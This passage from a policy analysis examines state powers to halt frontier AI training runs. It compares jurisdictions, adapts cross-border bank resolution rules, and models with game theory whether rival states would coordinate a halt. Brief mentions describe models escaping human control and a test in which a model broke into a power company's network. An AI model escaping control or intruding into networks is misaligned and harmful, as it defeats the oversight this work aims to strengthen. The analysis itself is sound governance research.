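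Sacks is right to worry about audits, since paying $5 million a year would matter little to Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. A high threshold would solve much of the problem, because a law that covers only the most expensive training runs would not apply to a business adapting a small model. His objection is weaker against the blocking power, which costs a company almost nothing until officials use it. A more serious worry is that officials could use this power to punish a company they disliked or help one they favoured. Amodei's process would make this harder, but a law could not rule it out.

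Amodei also tries to answer the charge of self-interest in other ways. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and he wants companies that comply with it to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions, though he considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". A company seeking protection from competitors would more likely have asked for a single national rule and a shield from lawsuits.

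Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and others think he asks for too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. On that view, a power that officials reserve for a clear danger is unsuitable.

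### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Two of the most prominent would regulate frontier developers mainly through disclosure and audits.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal, came out on 4 June. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

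The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, with sponsors from both parties. Its requirements increase with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The lawmakers' summary does not mention a power to stop training. Like the other bill, the act would replace differing state rules with a national standard, which Amodei opposes for frontier safety.

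Neither had become law by December. The government had instead reached a voluntary accord with six AI companies in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord would not count under the FSB's test for bank powers because it depends on the companies' consent.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Two academics whom Stanton interviewed disagree about whether it will become law. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

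### China's controls on public services

China regulates AI mostly when it is offered to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and make the company explain its training data and how its algorithms work. They can order the company to suspend the service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious.

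The measures do not apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do not cover training or internal use, and the EU's Act probably does not either.

Other Chinese laws fill some of the gap. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm from an emergency spread. That wording would fit a data centre, though the law was written for accidents, disasters, epidemics and public disorder. Research ethics rules from 2023 apply more directly to AI development. They require ethics review of research on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and let the reviewing committee suspend or end a project. But that committee usually belongs to the organisation doing the research, so it is a poor substitute for an outside authority.

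Officials can act within days, as China's did after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July, China's internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review and told Didi to stop registering new users, and on 4 July it told app stores to remove the app. Existing users could keep using it, so the result was close to the run-off that regulators impose on failing insurers.

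A company in China is also unlikely to defeat the authorities in court on a matter of national security. This is the main reason several Chinese powers are graded "general" while similar American ones are graded "contested", as the Chinese powers are not worded much more clearly.

China may adopt a dedicated AI law. Its economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That life cycle would normally include training, but it is unclear from the announcement whether officials would gain the power to stop training.

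### Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute cannot order developers to do anything.

UK ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the government can make regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do, including prohibiting specified activities. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones.

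On paper this covers all six powers. Within a weekend, the government could forbid a training run, make a cloud company disconnect the developer and send in inspectors. But the emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. A worrying test result during a training run might not qualify. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, for which Parliament passed a separate law.

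South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life cycle. The science ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

The last of these resembles a halt power, but the ministry can use it only if a company breaks the law. If a company assessed its risks properly and reported them honestly but was still training something dangerous, the ministry would have no violation to stop. Bank authorities faced this problem before 2008, when a bank could obey every rule and still run out of money. The South Korean fines are also tiny for a large developer, at no more than 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

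The United Arab Emirates matters because of its data centres. A campus under construction in Abu Dhabi is supposed to reach five gigawatts, enough for several of the largest training runs now feasible, with OpenAI among its users. The country has AI strategies and ethical guidelines but no general AI statute. Its government probably doesn't need one to stop a data centre. The country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42, the company building the campus.

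Influence of this kind may work faster than any statute, but an assessor could not count it as a halt power because it has no published conditions, and neither a developer nor another government could predict when the Emirati authorities would use it or refuse to.

### A gap before release, and no law to copy

Inspection is the most widespread of the six powers. The EU, China and South Korea hold it expressly, and the United States and Britain could use broader laws to inspect. The most common power to stop something is the power to withdraw a model from public use. The EU and China hold it expressly, Britain could obtain it in an emergency, and the United States has exercised something like it on a disputed legal basis. Both powers come from older regulation of products and online services, where the danger starts when a product or service reaches customers.

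If legal risk begins with release, a frontier AI developer can reduce that risk by keeping its best model private and using it for research. The model then has fewer users to harm, but it does its most consequential work where officials have the weakest powers, and outsiders may not know it exists.

Speed is a separate difficulty. The governments that could act within days would rely on broad laws about emergencies, exports or cybersecurity, which are poorly suited to AI development. The EU has more precise rules but no fast way to use them. South Korea has a milder version of this problem because its ministry can at least send inspectors.

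No state has a complete law that others could copy, so an AI standard would lack the example that Britain and the United States set for banks. A drafter could still borrow useful parts of existing laws. Britain's 2004 Act sets time limits, with parliamentary approval after a week and expiry after a month. The EU's Article 93 lets officials act on a "serious and substantiated concern" about risk, without waiting for an emergency or proving a violation. South Korea's inspections and Amodei's express mention of training would supply much of the rest. Almost every state would need to draft a new power over computing suppliers.

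The EU could probably create an express power to halt training with a smaller legal change than any other jurisdiction would need. It could remove the research exclusion for models above its computing threshold and add "suspend training" to the measures in Article 93. The amendment would be only a few lines long, but the European Parliament and most member states would have to agree to it. The power would apply most clearly to training inside the EU, but few of the largest training runs take place there.

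## Making a halt work across borders

Even a complete halt power reaches only the computers inside a state's territory and the companies its courts can punish. A frontier developer may train one model in several countries at once, so stopping the training can take several governments. Bank regulators faced a similar problem after 2008, and attributes 7, 8, 9 and 12 are their answer to it.

### How home and host authorities should cooperate

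The FSB starts with the authority's legal mandate, which should "empower and strongly encourage" it to seek a cooperative solution with foreign authorities (attribute 7.1). Officials might otherwise feel obliged to put local creditors first.

Each country also needs a fast way to give effect to a foreign resolution (7.5). If a home authority moves a failed bank's business to a bridge bank, the bank's loans and offices in a host country may still belong to the failed company until the host recognises the transfer or orders a matching one under its own law. The host can make either step conditional on fair treatment of creditors.

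Cull (2026), in *Being ready for cross-border resolution*, explains how Britain does this. The Bank of England first asks whether the foreign action would have broadly the same result as a British resolution. If so, it can refuse recognition only on one of five grounds:

- recognition would harm British financial stability
- Britain needs to use its own powers over the bank's local branch
- British creditors would fare worse than those in the home country
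- recognition would cost the British public finances a material amount
- recognition would breach human rights law

The Treasury has to approve the decision. In Japan and the United States, a court decides instead.

Britain first used this procedure in May 2021, to recognise losses that Ukraine had imposed in December 2016 on $595 million of English-law loans to PrivatBank. Cull cites the IMF's view that this was perhaps the first use of such a power anywhere. Recognition came more than four years after Ukraine imposed the losses, so the case doesn't show that Britain could recognise an order over a weekend.

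A host authority can also act alone, but only in exceptional cases, when the home authority does nothing or pays too little attention to the host's financial stability. The host should notify and consult the home authority first (7.3).

Attribute 12 requires countries to remove legal barriers to sharing information, and attribute 7 requires them to protect the information they receive. Each firm's crisis management group (attribute 8) brings together supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities and finance ministries from the countries that matter most to that firm. A written agreement (attribute 9) sets out who must notify whom, and before which decisions. Top officials review the firm's resolution plan at least once a year.

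These rules depend on one another. A host can recognise an order quickly only if it already knows roughly what the order will contain. It learns this in the crisis management group, and the group is of little use if its members can't legally share confidential information.

The system took time to build. The Financial Stability Board's *Implementing the FSB Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes* (2013) found that each of the largest firms had a crisis management group, but two groups had no foreign members and nobody had yet concluded a written agreement. Britain now runs three groups and belongs to 18 more as a host country.

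The relationships can help even when a bank isn't on the global list. American officials told the Bank of England on a Friday afternoon that they were closing Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's British subsidiary ran on its parent's technology, so HSBC could buy the subsidiary only if the Americans helped keep the systems working. German officials used their own powers to support the resolution at the bank's German branch.

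### The break-up of Sberbank Europe

Sberbank Europe, an Austrian bank owned by Russia's largest bank, was a harder case in 2022. It had subsidiaries in Slovenia, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, an online branch in Germany, and about 773,000 customers across the group. According to the Single Resolution Board's *Assessment of the conditions for resolution in respect of Sberbank Europe AG* (2023), the Board had planned to rebuild the Austrian parent through bail-in if it failed, because the subsidiaries probably couldn't survive a sudden separation.

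Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. American sanctions cut the group off from dollar payments, and depositors rushed to withdraw. On Friday, Russia's central bank barred the owner from sending help, and the Czech subsidiary closed at 2 p.m. On Saturday, the Czech central bank told the Board that it would wind the subsidiary down under Czech insolvency law. On Sunday, the European Central Bank declared the Austrian parent failing or likely to fail. The Board then froze the parent's payments until the end of Tuesday while it decided what to do, according to the Austrian Financial Market Authority (2022).

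By Tuesday the Board had dropped its plan. Wired-Gov's *Bank recovery and resolution*, a repost of a European Commission announcement, reports that the Board sold the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries to local banks and that both opened as normal on Wednesday. The Board decided that resolving the parent was not in the public interest and left it to Austrian insolvency law. The parent had only about 160 depositors in Austria and could no longer support its subsidiaries, and the Slovenian subsidiary was ready to replace the parent's services.

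The parent avoided insolvency. The Board's valuation had found that the parent was running out of cash, but not that its debts exceeded its assets. By May the Austrian deposit insurance scheme had paid out €926 million, and the Austrian Financial Market Authority expected the bank to repay all of it. The bank finished winding down and gave up its licence that December.

Elke König, who chaired the Board, called the outcome a success for financial stability, but said it showed the need to harmonise national insolvency laws (Agence Europe's *Sberbank case demonstrates importance of harmonising national insolvency regimes, says Elke König*). The success is weak evidence for voluntary cooperation, because Austria, Slovenia and Croatia all belong to the EU's banking union, where national authorities must carry out the Board's decisions. The Czech Republic is outside the union, and its authorities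 made their own decision.

The regulator of Republika Srpska, one of the two parts of Bosnia and Herzegovina, did the same. It took over the local subsidiary on 1 March and sold the shares to Nova banka. The Banking Agency of Republika Srpska's *Decision on initiation of the resolution process on „Sberbank“ a.d. Banja Luka* (2022) attributes the local run to the European Central Bank's verdict on the parent. That can be only partly right, because the withdrawals it describes began on 25 February, two days before the verdict. But the verdict may well have worsened the run, and a host has good reason to want a warning before such news becomes public.

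### Authorities left outside the group

A crisis management group can't include every country where a bank does business. In 2025 the FSB surveyed its members on how home authorities dealt with host authorities outside these groups. Contacts set up in normal times had worked well, partly because officials had already signed confidentiality agreements. But few of the outside hosts had used the FSB's procedure for working with the home authority to assess how much a bank's failure would affect their countries.

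The survey also found reasons to involve a country other than the size of the bank's business there. One is its time zone. Asian markets open first on Monday, so officials there may have to explain a decision made overnight in Europe. Some groups have admitted observers or set up wider groups. Members found this useful in a crisis, but officials may speak less freely in front of a larger audience.

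An AI version would need a different membership rule. A bank's group consists of countries where the bank already operates, but a developer might respond to a halt by moving to a country where it has never operated. The group would therefore need contacts in any state with a large amount of spare computing power.

### Where the computing is and who controls it

Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. American companies own the biggest cloud services, and another American company, Nvidia, designs most of the advanced chips that data centres elsewhere depend on. Control can also be split between countries, as at the Abu Dhabi campus that an Emirati company is building partly for OpenAI.

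Chinese developers have already got round restrictions on importing Nvidia's best chips by renting time on chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this rented access entirely.

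The rule suggests that a state that controls the supply of chips can influence work in foreign data centres without asking other countries to recognise its orders. But it would be an awkward basis for a shared halt power, because it singles out companies by nationality rather than by how dangerous their work is, and it gives China another reason to make its own chips. Licensing also gives a state less leverage once chips are delivered, since an installed chip will keep running unless its operator obeys an order to stop.

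Some parts of an AI project are easier to move abroad than others. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes and could be sent abroad over a 10-gigabit connection in just under an hour. The files needed to resume training are several times larger but could still be sent within a day. Chips take much longer to replace. A developer that lost 60,000 of them would have to find a data centre with that many free, or wait for one to be built.

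### A halt that the home state orders

Suppose a developer based in state A is training a model on 100,000 chips, with 60,000 in A, 30,000 in B and 10,000 in C. The training run has 30 days left. The developer keeps saved copies of the weights in A and C, while the machines in B hold them only in working memory. On Friday evening, A's authority concludes that the model is dangerous and orders a halt.

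A can order the developer to stop its work everywhere and punish its managers if they refuse. If everyone obeys, A needs foreign help only to confirm that the work has stopped. Enforcement becomes harder if a foreign subsidiary or a group of employees continues the work, perhaps with encouragement from its own government.

With no common standard, the chips in A stop within hours and inspectors secure the copy there. A's officials then have to find someone to call in B. They may have to go through the foreign ministry, and A's own law may forbid them to share the test results. B's officials are sympathetic but have no law for stopping a training run, and their emergency powers might not cover a danger when the only evidence for it is another country's test report.

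If the developer can keep using the 40,000 chips in B and C, the run will finish in 75 days instead of 30. That gives diplomats time to persuade B, but not to protect the saved copy in C, which an employee could send to a fourth country before officials in C respond.

The table compares this with what could happen if all three states had adopted a standard. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Power needed | No common standard | With a standard |
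|---|---|---|---|
| Warn B and C | Sharing confidential information | Days, through diplomats | Before A serves the order |
| Secure the copy in C | C's power over weights | Perhaps never | As A serves the order |
| Stop the chips in A | A's halt power | Within hours | Within hours |
| Stop the chips in B and C | Power over computing suppliers | Weeks, if B and C find a suitable law | Within 12 hours |
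| Confirm the halt | Inspection | A relies on the developer's word for work abroad | Inspectors in all three states report within 72 hours |

The faster version depends on work done in advance. The developer's halt plan would list every copy of the weights, and A would already have shown B and C a draft order, as Switzerland did with its plan for Credit Suisse. C would act at the same time as A, because the weights can escape faster than anything else. B would also forbid its data centre from saving a new copy of the weights as the run ended.

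B and C would still need grounds for refusing a halt, and the British list adapts fairly easily. B might refuse if the halt would disable essential services there, or if A had spared its own companies while stopping foreign ones. The states should also agree in advance who bears the cost. At $2 an hour for each chip, B's data centre would lose about $1.4 million a day. Having to pay for that would give A a reason to be careful about ordering a halt.

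### If the home state refuses to act

Suppose B's officials think the model is dangerous but A's do not. B can stop the 30,000 chips on its own territory, but the developer continues on the other 70,000 and finishes in about 43 days instead of 30. If C also stops the chips on its territory, the run takes 50 days, a delay of less than three weeks. Both saved copies survive, although C can lock up the one it holds.

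A standard would help B in smaller ways. Through the crisis management group, B would probably have seen the test results earlier, and A would have to explain its refusal to the other members. C would also have a procedure for supporting B's order, provided the standard let one host support another. The financial rules have no such procedure, because recognition under attribute 7.5 is for measures that the home authority has taken.

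The rule on notice would also need to be reversed. A bank's host authority should consult the home authority before it acts, since a surprise could start a run. In AI, advance notice could give the developer time to transfer the weights elsewhere. B should therefore be able to freeze the work first and consult A within, for example, 24 hours.

Bank regulators also try to stop host authorities from holding on to a group's money in a crisis, because doing so weakens the rest of the group. Cull lists this impulse among those that planning and joint exercises help to restrain. An AI authority, however, would usually want hosts to keep model weights where they are, because weights are easier to guard when they are locked in one place.

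Even with these changes, B's influence would depend mainly on how much of the computing it hosted. A host with a small share can delay a model but not prevent it. No foreign host could do much more than delay an American developer that trains mostly in the United States, but the United States could probably stop a foreign company that rented most of its chips from American data centres.

### Should one halt order trigger others automatically?

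Under Attribute 7.2, countries should not have laws that trigger action automatically when a foreign authority intervenes in a bank. If every host country closed its local branch as soon as the home authority stepped in, little of the bank would be left to reopen. Each host keeps the right to act, but someone has to decide that action is necessary.

With AI, the main danger is that the work will continue in another state. If B and C each take a week to consider A's order, the developer has a week to move. It also has a reason to put its data centres in whichever state is slowest to decide. Orders that took effect in all the member states at once would remove that advantage, except in states that refused the standard. Copying the Key Attributes would most clearly be a mistake here.

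But if halt orders took effect abroad automatically, one government's error or abuse could stop work everywhere. Other states might have to enforce an unpublished order, like the one the United States sent Anthropic in June 2026, without reading it. A government could also halt a rival's research on a pretext, or stop a company that had criticised it. Another country's courts might reasonably refuse to enforce an order that nobody there had examined.

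A time limit would reduce this danger. An automatic order could cover only the named training run and copies of the weights, and lapse after 72 hours in any state that had not confirmed it. If A's order turned out to be a mistake, the 40,000 idle chips in B and C would have cost about $5.8 million, again at $2 per chip per hour, which is a modest sum for a company training a frontier model. The standard would also have to stop A from issuing a fresh order every 72 hours on the same grounds.

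A narrower rule might be easier to accept. While a halt was in force, data centres in other member states could not give the developer extra computing power for the halted run. Existing work in B and C would continue until officials there decided otherwise, but the developer could not replace the 60,000 chips it had lost in A. Because limiting computing power would not affect the saved copies, the rule would also need an automatic ban on moving them.

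The short freeze seems better when the danger may be immediate, since a narrow rule leaves 40,000 chips running. For a slower danger, such as a steady speed-up in AI research, each state has time to decide for itself.

### What agencies and companies would share

Bank authorities have detailed rules for protecting the confidential information they share with each other. The FSB advises them to limit access to staff who need the information, to punish leaks, and to ask the source before passing anything on. It also wants information received from abroad to be exempt from freedom of information laws. If an authority meets these conditions, others shouldn't cite confidentiality as a reason to refuse it information.

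AI companies would have more to lose than banks from sharing confidential information with foreign governments. A bank's cash position on a Friday is highly sensitive that weekend but matters little a month later, whereas a better training method can stay valuable for a year or more. A developer would also worry about which foreign officials saw its information, particularly if they had ties to a rival company. Anthropic kept most of METR's most informative evidence out of the public report, and would probably resist sending that evidence to several governments.

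Intelligence agencies already follow a rule much like the FSB's, under which the agency that supplied a secret decides who else may see it. They might warn others that a model was dangerous without revealing how they knew, especially if they had learned it by spying on the developer. Some evidence is also dangerous to share. A report showing how a model broke into a power company's network would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

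The group could solve part of this problem by separating the facts needed to carry out an order from the evidence for it. To freeze work for 72 hours, B and C need to know which run to stop, how many chips it uses and where the copies are. None of this reveals how the developer trains its models. The FSB suggests that banks should be able to produce essential information quickly, for example within 24 hours, but a developer would have to keep its list of copies ready at all times.

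B and C would need to see the evidence before they extended the halt, since they would have to defend it in their own courts. Attribute 12 allows countries to restrict the most sensitive material to top officials, though few ministers could judge an AI safety test alone. A could instead invite a few technical experts from B and C to read the file on A's premises and question the people who ran the tests. Close allies would probably accept this. A would be less likely to invite experts from a government it suspected of wanting the technology for itself, and that government would have little reason to prolong a costly halt on A's word.

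## Whether rival AI states would adopt the standard

A joint halt like the one described above works only if every state involved has already passed the necessary laws. Governments that had just paid for bank rescues had strong domestic reasons to pass resolution laws. The United States and China would need similar reasons to adopt halt powers while each is trying to stay ahead of the other.

### The case in four premises

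The argument for a standard runs roughly as follows:

1. Every leading AI state has an interest in being able to stop a dangerous project on its own territory.
2. Holding a halt power costs a state little, because the state does not have to use it.
3. Regular reviews would reveal which states lack the power.
4. A coordinated halt is more likely if every leading state holds the power.

If all this is true, rival states could adopt the same standard without trusting each other much, since each would be acting for its own benefit.

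The easiest claim to defend is that each state has an interest in being able to stop a project. A model that went wrong would probably harm its developer's own computers and customers first, many of them in the home country. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it already wanted to restrict a leading developer's models. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival.

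A standard about powers over companies would not cover a government's own projects. A defence ministry that trains a model in its own data centre needs no statute to stop, because a minister can give the order. Rivals may fear such projects most, and they would learn nothing about them from the standard.

Holding a power to halt AI development costs less than using it, but it costs money even if officials never use it. The state has to pay inspectors, and developers have to write and rehearse halt plans. Investors might also want a higher return. If they asked for an extra 0.1 percentage points a year on $100 billion of data centres, the industry would pay an extra $100 million a year.

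Some governments may also resist the standard because it would take away a diplomatic excuse. A government without a halt power can truthfully tell a worried neighbour that its law does not allow a halt. Once it has the power, it must either use it or explain why not, and after an accident its own voters will ask for the same explanation.

The record so far gives some reason to doubt that the power is as useful, or has as few drawbacks, as the argument supposes. None of the six governments compared earlier has an express power to stop training. This is partly because legislators wrote the first AI laws with products in mind, so they may not have dealt with training yet. But California's governor vetoed a bill that came fairly close to creating such a power.

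### What reviews would and would not reveal

Laws are mostly public, so reviewers could spot a missing statute fairly reliably. They would learn less about a state that relies on informal influence over its companies, and even less about whether officials would use a power to halt AI development. For example, Switzerland's bail-in law would have passed a review a month before the Swiss authorities chose not to use it.

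Reviews also depend on members taking part. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, peer reviews are an obligation of membership. Yet Russia remains a member while its authorities stay away from meetings by agreement. The FSB still relies on 2021 information for Russia's entries in its tables on bank and insurance law, so the tables are not a reliable guide to what the Russian authorities could do with a failing bank today.

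The FSB can manage without Russia, which is not home to any global systemically important bank, but an AI standard would need both the United States and China. If either of them stopped attending after a diplomatic quarrel, the reviews would lose most of their value, and the other would have an obvious reason to stop answering questions about itself.

### Whether shared powers make a joint halt likelier

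A promise to halt AI development means little from a government that can't legally stop its own developers. Shared powers would at least make the promise believable. Suppose each of two governments has a 50 per cent chance of finding a lawful way to stop its developers within days, and there is a 20 per cent chance that both would want to halt. If these chances are independent, the chance of a joint halt is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 per cent. Good halt laws might raise each government's chance of finding a lawful way to 90 per cent, which would raise the chance of a joint halt to about 16 per cent.

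That is more than three times as likely, but the probability cannot exceed 20 per cent unless the governments become more willing. The premise is therefore true, but how much it matters depends on the governments' willingness, which is where AI differs most from banking.

### Holding the power and using it

In a simple example, two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to enact a halt power. Enacting it lowers a state's payoff by 1. Being able to stop its own dangerous projects raises that payoff by 3, whatever its rival does. If both states have the power, the chance of a joint halt adds another 2 to each state's payoff. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

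| Holding the power | B enacts it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A enacts it** | A 4, B 4 | A 2, B 0 |
| **A does not** | A 0, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by enacting the power whatever B does, and so does B. Neither needs to trust the other.

A more sceptical government might value the power over its own developers at only 0.5, perhaps because it thinks its emergency laws would be good enough. It would lose 0.5 by enacting the power alone, but gain 1.5 if both states enacted it. A standard would probably be most useful to governments like this, because it would give them a way to legislate at the same time.

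Now suppose both states hold the power, and testers find signs of danger in each state's leading project. A state that continues while its rival halts gains a lead worth 10, and the rival loses 10. Each project that continues also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 100, so each state's expected loss is 5 per continuing project.

| Using the power | B halts | B continues |
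|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A 0, B 0 | A −15, B +5 |
| **A continues** | A +5, B −15 | A −10, B −10 |

If B halts, A gets 5 by continuing and 0 by halting. If B continues, A gets −10 by continuing and −15 by halting. A therefore continues either way. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get −10, though each would have got 0 if both had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and passing a halt law does not change any of the payoffs in the table.

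Bank regulators faced little of this. In the simplified bank used earlier, a government that bailed out the bank lost 5 that a bail-in would have saved. It bore that loss itself, and a neighbour that used bail-in did not fall behind. Banks that expected a rescue could borrow more cheaply, which gave governments a mild reason not to adopt the standard. But no finance minister thought that leaving a failing bank unresolved would help the country dominate the next century, while some officials do think something like that about continuing to develop AI.

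### What might make a halt worth it

Those who expect more cooperation reply that the danger would spread beyond the country that caused it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he listed loss of control over AI systems as one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and concentration of power.

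The example already includes a shared risk, but it is too small to outweigh the lead. If each continuing project added 20 percentage points of risk instead of 5, a state that continued alone would get −10, which is worse than the 0 from a joint halt. A state whose rival continued would get −30 by halting and −40 by continuing. Halting would therefore be better whatever the rival did. This is true for any added risk above 10 points, the level at which the harm a state expects from its own project equals the value of the lead.

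This reply is strong if governments believe the risk is that high, but they may not, and they may disagree with each other. A government that puts the risk at 20 points would halt even if a rival that puts it at 5 continued, and would then be at −30 by its own estimate. Joint testing might bring the two estimates closer, which a halt law cannot do.

The length of the halt also matters. A lead worth 10 might take six months to build, while two weeks of extra work might be worth only 1. A model about to escape its developer's control would be just as dangerous as before, so continuing alone during a two-week halt would give 1 − 5, or −4. Rivals might therefore agree to a short halt over an immediate danger much more readily than to a six-month pause.

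The small number of leading developers also helps. Wilkinson and colleagues cite forecasts of $98 billion for China's AI investment in 2025 and $110 billion for private AI investment in the United States, and say the two countries together outspend the rest of the world. Watching a few companies and their largest data centres is much easier than watching every bank that might launder money, so a state would find it hard to continue a very large project in secret. But a single holdout among the main AI states could make a halt pointless, whereas the FSB could wait years for Brazil to finish its bail-in law.

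The halting states could also change these payoffs by restricting the supply of chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If the governments concerned could cut off a state that refused to halt, its lead might be worth only 3. Continuing alone would then give it −2. If the other state continued, halting would give it −8 and continuing would give it −10, so halting would again be the better choice.

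Cutting off chip supplies takes months to have much effect because the chips already installed keep working. It would therefore be most useful in a long halt, when the temptation to continue development is greatest. Its weakness is that the United States and its allies could use it against China, at least until China makes enough good chips of its own, but nobody could easily use it against the United States.

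### A stability board for technology

*The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, borrowed from the FSB in proposing a "Geotechnology Stability Board". It compared leading technology companies to systemically important banks. National regulators would pool their expertise through the board, try to prevent AI crises and respond together when one occurred. The board would also deal with the companies directly.

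Bremmer and Suleyman wanted two other arrangements alongside the board. A scientific body like the UN's climate panel would assess the facts, and the United States and China would negotiate limits on an AI arms race, much as nuclear powers have done. The board would therefore not have to solve the rivalry problem by itself.

The proposal adopts the FSB's role as a coordinator but leaves out the legal powers that the Key Attributes set out. A board of regulators could meet within hours of an incident and find that half its members had no legal power to act.

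### Certifying countries and limiting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposed a tougher approach. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, checking whether each jurisdiction's regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export AI chips to them.

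This gives a reluctant government a much better reason to comply than an embarrassing peer review does. It resembles the Financial Action Task Force's lists, except that governments would impose the penalties instead of leaving that to banks. Members could also choose to include halt powers in the certification.

A middle-sized country could use trade limits to refuse AI products from another middle-sized country, but refusing everything that depended on American AI would disrupt much of its own economy. Trade limits would probably work best once the United States or China had joined and wanted other countries to follow. The plan also understandably leaves out military AI, because states would be unlikely to accept inspection of it.

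### Treaties that would bind states to halt

Other authors want states to stop now instead of preparing to stop later. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor smaller ones. States would also move large groups of AI chips to sites that inspectors could watch, and restrict some research.

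That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. It would make all of today's frontier training runs illegal. A treaty like this directly addresses the prisoner's dilemma, because inspectors would tell each state whether the other had stopped, and the members could act against any that cheated.

The standard would also require the most from governments that currently oppose such constraints. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both leading powers at present. In their view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it can regulate its own industry, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes.

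Rival states could more easily accept a standard of minimum powers, because each government would still decide whether to halt, and reviewers could read its statute without seeing any model weights. But reviewers would need some access to confirm that a halt had worked, so China's objection to such access would return when the powers were tested or used.

### Agreeing the protocols before a crisis

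The Chatham House paper starts from the view that a crisis may finally make cooperation possible. Wilkinson and colleagues cite nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl and the FSB after the financial crisis as examples. They recommend that states draft agreements now and keep them ready.

Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended an ozone treaty to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough countries supported it. An AI draft would need a fixed core and optional parts that states could choose from to suit the crisis, and it would rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Governments could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until the agreement was due to enter into force.

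Banking offers some evidence that preparing before a crisis speeds up the response, since advance work helped the Swiss government set up its public lending facility quickly in 2023. But a draft agreement does not give inspectors the right to enter a building. If each parliament had to pass a halt law after the crisis began, the authorities would still lose the first few weeks.

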